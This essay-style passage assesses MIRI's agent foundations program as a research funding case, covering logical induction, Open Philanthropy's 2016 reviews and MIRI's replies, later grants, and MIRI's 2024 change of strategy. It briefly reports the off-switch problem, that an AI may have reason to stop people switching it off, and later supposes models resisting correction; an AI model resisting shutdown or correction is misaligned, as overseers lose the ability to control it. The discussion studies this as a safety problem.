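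For exploratory experiments, Fischer looks instead for some initial reason to think the area will yield something, and equipment versatile enough to follow up whatever appears. Equipment or training useful for other purposes keeps some of its value if the program fails. But a very large project can tie up money that better ideas will need later. The plan European physicists are considering for a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, for example, runs for more than 70 years.

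The possibility that an accepted theory will collapse is another reason to support alternatives, and Virmajoki thinks it can be a good one even if a collapse is unlikely. However, it applies to almost any serious alternative, so it doesn't help a funder choose among them. It is a better reason to give several a little money each than to fund one in full.

Sometimes a low cost is enough to justify funding. If a smaller version of the example program had the same 2% chance of success but cost 15 instead of 50, it would gain 5 on average without any test. If the program can't be run that cheaply, and its tools and training would be of no use elsewhere, the funder should probably refuse. Refusing would not mean that the program is wrong or crackpot, and the funder can tell the applicants what kind of test would change the decision.

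## Agent foundations put to the same tests

Nobody has found an easy way to test whether agent foundations will help align AI, so it is the hardest kind of program to fund. An outsider can still learn a lot about how its researchers work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published most of its reviewers' reports on three papers from MIRI, then the centre of the field, and MIRI published a point-by-point reply.

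### Why its supporters start with theory

Agent foundations researchers want a mathematical theory of agents because they expect engineers to build AI systems far more capable than people. They think nobody will be able to make such a system safe if the engineers don't understand how it reasons.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explains the method used at MIRI, which he directed at the time. Researchers imagine designing a safe AI system with a computer the size of Jupiter and look for the problems they still couldn't solve. Real systems will need shortcuts, but Soares argues that a shortcut to a method that wouldn't work probably won't work well either.

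Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives an example in an appendix to the same document. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers first have to state this as a precise problem, then solve it for a system with unlimited computing power, and only much later find a solution that works in practice. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal, to make the system indifferent to being switched off, "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky still counts it as progress because people could then see exactly what they had to fix.

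This is a reasonable way to describe early research, but if a failed proposal counts as progress because it clarified a problem, a funder needs some other way to tell whether the program is failing. People also built working steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat. Soares would answer that an exploding steam engine, unlike a failure of advanced AI, could not end the world.

### The problem behind logical induction

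Logical induction is a good result to examine because MIRI considered it better than its own earlier work and it later led a funder to give more money. It concerns uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet.

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer. It contains the rule

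if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit too. The theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know, which no person or computer can do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 30% chance must be willing to buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another, which settles some of the bets.

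A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its trades for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0 when given 7" and "this program outputs 1 when given 7" at 70 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40 and pays out at most $1, because the program can't do both. If the reasoner repeats the mistake for 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader's profits grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually stop making this mistake, and it can do so before anyone has run the program.

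The criterion also makes the reasoner learn from frequencies. If it prices each claim that a given late digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents, a trader can sell shares in 1,000 such claims for $300 and expect to pay out about $100. To limit the risk, the trader sells a few at a time and waits for the digits. The price therefore has to fall towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

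Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used a similar argument to defend ordinary probability theory, showing that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone who broke the theory's rules. But a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the customer doesn't can do the same, so every real reasoner loses. Garrabrant and colleagues' main change was to consider only bookmakers whose strategies a computer could work out efficiently.

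They also constructed a program that meets the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader sees no reason to buy or sell. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that the large trader can't exploit.

### What it achieves and what it leaves undone

Garrabrant and colleagues compared their algorithm with 17 properties that a good reasoner might have. Many came from philosophers and mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, so MIRI did not invent those to suit its result, although it did choose which properties to list.

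| Property | Does the program have it? |
|---|---|
| A computer can carry it out | Yes, by design |
| Efficient traders can't exploit it | Yes, by design |
| Ten others, including consistency in the long run, learning from frequencies and trusting its own future beliefs | Yes, as consequences of the criterion |
| Growing certain of a true general rule as it sees more examples | No; this conflicts with other properties on the list |
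| Running fast enough to use | No |
| Working out which questions are worth its time | No |
| Reasoning sensibly about impossible situations, and counting old evidence in favour of a new theory | Unclear |

The researchers derived ten properties from a criterion they had not built around them, which suggests that the criterion describes something real about good reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) later gave a shorter account of the same idea.

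The guarantees mostly concern the distant future. Because the criterion only rules out unlimited profits, someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and the prices would still meet the criterion. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to an engineer who needs an AI system to reason well soon. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

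Even a fast version would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved. It would assign probabilities, but it would not choose actions or give a system good goals. An agent that is itself a program has to consider what would happen if it chose something its code will never choose, so reasoning about impossible situations matters to the field. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, and somebody would still have to connect the theory to them.

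### Intermediate goals

MIRI named a mathematical goal and then reached it. In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced two separate methods. One respected logical relations, so it wouldn't give two incompatible statements a combined probability above 1. The other learned from frequencies, as in the example of π. MIRI said the remaining problem was to find a single set of methods that did both. By September, it had done this with logical induction.

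Other goals turned out to be impossible or unhelpful. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method could have a certain set of desirable properties at once, and "Logical Induction" gave one of them up. Soares also reports that MIRI tried building self-improving agents out of separate modules and soon found that this didn't solve the intended problem. So the researchers could discover that an idea was wrong without running an experiment.

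But all of these goals were mathematical, and none of the results could have shown that the program is irrelevant to real AI systems. If logical induction had proved impossible, supporters could have looked for another theory of reasoning and still believed that alignment needs one. The program's theorems therefore pass the intermediate-result test, but its claim to be useful does poorly on it.

### What reviewers thought in 2016

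Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy recent results. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers three of them, but not logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. Outside computer scientists mainly judged the quality of the work, while Open Philanthropy's technical advisers mainly judged whether it would make AI safer.

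The most successful paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned software that checks mathematical proofs. Before installing a new version of itself, a program might check a proof that the new version is safe. The new version would need to check proofs about its own successor, and so on. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but the paper showed how to allow any chosen number of successive checks by assuming that larger and larger infinite sets exist.

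The outside reviewer called this "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that the paper did not apply the method to any actual self-updating program. One of the advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, not by proving theorems, so the problem might never come up.

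The other two papers, whose methods logical induction later combined, did much worse. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on logical relations, complained that its algorithm was extremely slow and gave no way to tell how close its current answer was to its final one. Another wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods didn't.

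*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), the paper on learning from frequencies, received the harshest reviews. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on, though they suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was how to reason without enough of it.

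The two outside reviewers of that paper disagreed about the earlier research and about how hard the results were. The first listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed results and objected that MIRI had described some of this research incorrectly. The second knew of no earlier work on unlimited delays. The first thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up properly, while the second thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. The first reviewer knew the related research better and found more specific faults, but rated the work as harder, so a funder would have learned little by averaging their scores.

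Open Philanthropy judged the overall output comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper makes it less likely that the reviewers were simply dismissing outsiders.

Agent foundations passed the specialist-engagement test in one sense, since experts had read the work closely. But a funder had paid for much of that reading, so it did not show that specialists would have read the papers, or built on them, if nobody had asked.

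### How MIRI answered

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) linked to the reviews, described them as "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with nearly everything in one of the two harsh reviews of the paper on delays. He also accepted that the lack of natural examples was a weakness of *Inductive Coherence*.

Soares admitted that the disputed proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor clarified two of the disputed steps, and the authors revised the paper the day after the grant announcement. In his reply, Soares did not mention a third objection, that the proof treated a random quantity as if it were fixed. The reviewer had suggested a way to correct that step too.

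Soares disagreed with the reviewers on some technical points, and an outside specialist could check who was right. For example, a reviewer asked why the paper had ignored a standard method that gives more weight to whichever predictors have done best so far. Soares replied that the method fails on an example in the paper, where results come in long batches, one coin toss decides every result in a batch, and the forecaster sees no results until the batch is over. After a batch of 1s, the method gives more weight to the predictor that always predicts 1, although the next batch is equally likely to be all 0s.

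Soares also said that neither of the criticised papers was very compelling by itself and that the interesting part was how they fitted together. MIRI's April announcement had already presented the two papers as halves of one problem, and Soares had told Open Philanthropy before the reviews that he thought of them as a single result, so he doesn't seem to have invented this explanation in response to bad reviews.

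He had also forecast how the outside reviewers would respond:

| Paper | Forecast of "bad" | Forecast of "meh" | Forecast of "good" | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable |

The forecasts were roughly right for the first two papers and too pessimistic about the third. Soares had also expected no serious technical flaws, so the gaps in the proof counted against him. Making forecasts that others can score is good conduct and rare among grant applicants.

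One part of MIRI's position was less open to correction. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not the research was making progress. If so, a lukewarm review has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a funder learns almost nothing from it. Yudkowsky similarly expected the most useful ideas to look obvious to any reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. Both claims could be true, but a crackpot could say the same about any bad review. A program that uses this defence should name another check it would accept.

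Soares offered only a partial answer. He wrote that MIRI chose its problems using mathematical intuitions that were hard to explain, and that people could judge those intuitions better as MIRI built a record of solving problems or failing to. That is fair, but a funder still has no date by which to decide. On the response-to-failure test, MIRI handled criticism of its theorems well, but was less good at handling doubts about its choice of problems.

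### Fit, standing and growth

Agent foundations fits established mathematics well, but it fits less well with how people build AI. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

As an example of more promising research, one adviser cited researchers who had found that Q-learning, a popular way to train AI systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. They then developed a version that corrects this, and it worked better in practice. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but thought other researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by choosing problems that didn't suit existing fields.

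That is a sensible way for a small nonprofit to avoid duplicating other people's work. Because it means choosing problems that few specialists already care about, it partly explains the weak outside interest, but it doesn't show that those problems are important.

The researchers' standing was mixed. Kumar was a major contributor to the proof-checking software that his paper used. But one reviewer described the *Inductive Coherence* team as smart but lacking computer science "sensibilities", and Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had little practical experience with machine learning. The historical cases suggest that a funder shouldn't give much weight to either point.

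The program has more trouble with the growth test. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist outside MIRI and one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, had worked with MIRI's researchers on earlier papers. But Open Philanthropy's reports on its 2016 and 2017 grants mention no independent group that had used MIRI's methods to get new results. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers and had thought about the subject the longest. This may mean the work looks better to people who understand it, or that people who find it promising spend longer on it.

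In 2017 the program officer who had spent 100 hours studying the agenda estimated that it had about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, even if the theory matured. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. He also thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways people approve of. But few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered good philosophy, so he knew that a lack of outside interest could be misleading. He wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong.

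### One enthusiastic review

When Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI, it said renewing support after two years would probably require a clearer case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. In October 2017, only 13 months later, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy does not name the reviewer but describes them as an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. It had not previously found such a researcher who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because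 it had made several other grants in the area.

The review also weakens MIRI's argument that outsiders would rarely be impressed without long discussions, unless the reviewer had such discussions. The strength of this evidence depends on how many researchers the funder asked. If 5% of outstanding researchers would be enthusiastic about a program with no value, a funder who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. If Open Philanthropy asked only two or three, the review was much stronger evidence.

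The review mainly assessed technical quality. Open Philanthropy's larger doubt in 2016 had been about relevance, which even an excellent theorem doesn't settle. The decision could still have been right, since a small chance of a very large benefit can justify a grant. But it didn't follow the plan to wait for a clearer case that the research was useful.

Open Philanthropy made a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). It saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before. The three grants total about $6.9 million and were for MIRI as a whole, not only for agent foundations.

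### MIRI changes course

MIRI has changed direction several times. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began to focus on alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a different program, with much more engineering, from 2017 to 2020. Soares said in December 2020 that the engineering program had "largely failed". (He was not referring to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.)

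By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. AI was advancing so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had not yet found other funding.

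In December, MIRI (2024) said it still supported some alignment research. But it now considered human extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend development of the most advanced AI.

MIRI's argument was about time, which brought it closer to its old critics. It did not say that it had found a mistake in the mathematics or that the problems didn't matter. The 20 years in the advisers' warning about deep learning end in 2036. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. If both the advisers and the researchers were right, agent foundations would probably be too late.

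MIRI ended a program it had promoted for a decade, which is good evidence of legitimate conduct. It is weaker evidence that the program was wrong, because MIRI's leaders had also lost hope in most other technical research. The strategy update says "not much progress has been made to date" across the whole field, including at MIRI.

Some of the former MIRI team have continued the research independently, and newer groups such as Dovetail have taken up related problems. The field is still so small that slow progress could be due to either poor ideas or too few researchers, as with continental drift in the 1940s.

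### Does the field need experiments?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair explains why he sees no use for experiments in his own work. He argues that scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it, while AI researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what will result from them. The powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. Present AI models don't behave in the way he wants to understand.

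Altair's main comparison is with Alan Turing, who worked out a general theory of computation in 1936 without any experiments on electronic computers. People also designed programming languages before they had machines to run them, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. These examples show that theory can come first when people have found the right concepts, but not that agent foundations has found them. Altair admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

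Two of Altair's other examples work less well. Cosmologists learned the history of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists got their first reactors and bombs mostly right. But both could do without one particular experiment because they had a great deal of other data. Cosmologists had telescope observations, and nuclear physicists had spent years measuring how neutrons behave.

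In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, an anonymous commenter who says they don't work on AI safety replied to Altair. Their main objection is that a mathematical model can be perfectly consistent and still describe nothing important. For each model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar ones don't, and researchers can only tell them apart by checking them against the world.

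The critic also notes that researchers already have agents to study. People are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and present AI models are easy to test. The critic asks why a theory of agents that applies to neither would apply to the first dangerous AI system, which may be just as messy. This is the hardest objection for Altair to answer. He could say that his theory describes what agents approach as they become more capable. But then it should predict some trend as AI models improve, which people could look for now.

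The critic is less convincing when claiming that work like Altair's has "failed universally". Another commenter, aysja, lists ideas that began with thought or mathematics, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on relativity. The critic replies that these theories succeeded only because scientists later checked them by experiment. That reply works well for relativity but less well for Turing, whose theorems were true before anyone built a computer, although people needed real computers to learn how useful the theorems were.

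Another disagreement is about whether agency has a neat theory. The critic quotes Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who contrasts the movements of planets with the success of new companies. Simple mathematics describes planetary motion very well, but someone looking for an elegant equation for successful companies might waste years. Computation turned out to be more like planetary motion. Nobody yet knows which of the two agency resembles. Altair is confident that it has a neat theory, but this is a guess that the research is supposed to test.

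Altair's reasons justify doing theory before experiments, but not ignoring experiments altogether. An individual theorist may reasonably work only on proofs, but a funder paying for the whole field should expect somebody in it to look for places where the theory applies to real systems.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about agent foundations often mix up three questions: whether the mathematics is sound, whether the researchers behave legitimately, and whether the work matters for AI.

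The mathematics seems mostly sound. A reviewer found gaps in one proof, and the authors responded. The paper on proof-checking impressed a specialist, and logical induction comes with full proofs that anyone can examine. However, a correct proof, even a machine-checked one, doesn't make a theorem relevant.

The researchers' conduct is legitimate by the definition used here. They publish their arguments, admit errors and have dropped ideas that didn't work, and MIRI closed its own program. The main weakness is the claim that outsiders can't easily judge which problems are important, because it protects the central claim from the people best placed to criticise it. Altair's difficulty in imagining a useful experiment has a similar effect. But Altair and Soares both asked for criticism and discussed it in public, so neither weakness amounts to refusing correction.

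Agent foundations is weakest on relevance. The argument that it is relevant depends on analogies with Turing and probability theory, and on the belief that people can't make powerful AI safe without understanding its reasoning. The evidence against its relevance is also indirect. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were doubtful, deep learning has advanced quickly, and MIRI no longer expects results in time. An evaluator could reasonably put the chance that the work will matter at a few percent or at 20%.

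### What would change a fair evaluator's mind

The best evidence of relevance would be a successful prediction about trained AI systems, derived from the theory, that other researchers didn't expect. For example, researchers might use a theorem about agents to predict that models will start to resist correction under certain training conditions, and an independent laboratory might then observe this. One such success would be stronger evidence than several more theorems, provided the researchers had also published their failed predictions.

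In a smaller test based on logical induction, researchers could train one AI model so that simple trading strategies can't profit from its probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, and a second by standard methods to give accurate probabilities. If the first model did clearly better on new kinds of statement, the theory would have a practical use. If it did no better, that would remove one possible link between the theory and real systems, but it wouldn't refute the whole program.

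Progress inside the field would count for less but still help. A version of logical induction with useful guarantees after a limited time would answer one of the reviewers' main complaints. Other good signs would be people with no ties to MIRI using the methods to solve their own problems, or the field's researchers beginning to agree on definitions.

An evaluator should lower their estimate of agent foundations if safety researchers solve problems such as the off switch by training and testing models, without using any of the theory. They should also lower it if the field solves a string of problems without changing how anyone builds or checks AI. This second test has become more practical now that AI systems can prove hard theorems. If these systems settle many of the field's open questions in the next few years and engineers still find no use for the answers, supporters will no longer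 be able to blame the lack of practical results on a shortage of mathematicians.

An evaluator should also watch how the researchers respond to failed predictions. If they predicted a trend in AI models, didn't find it, and then said the models were still too weak for the theory to apply, the evaluator should ask how capable a model would have to be. A definite answer would keep the claim open to correction. If the required level rose each time a better model appeared, the program would be starting to behave like a crackpot one, however good its theorems were.
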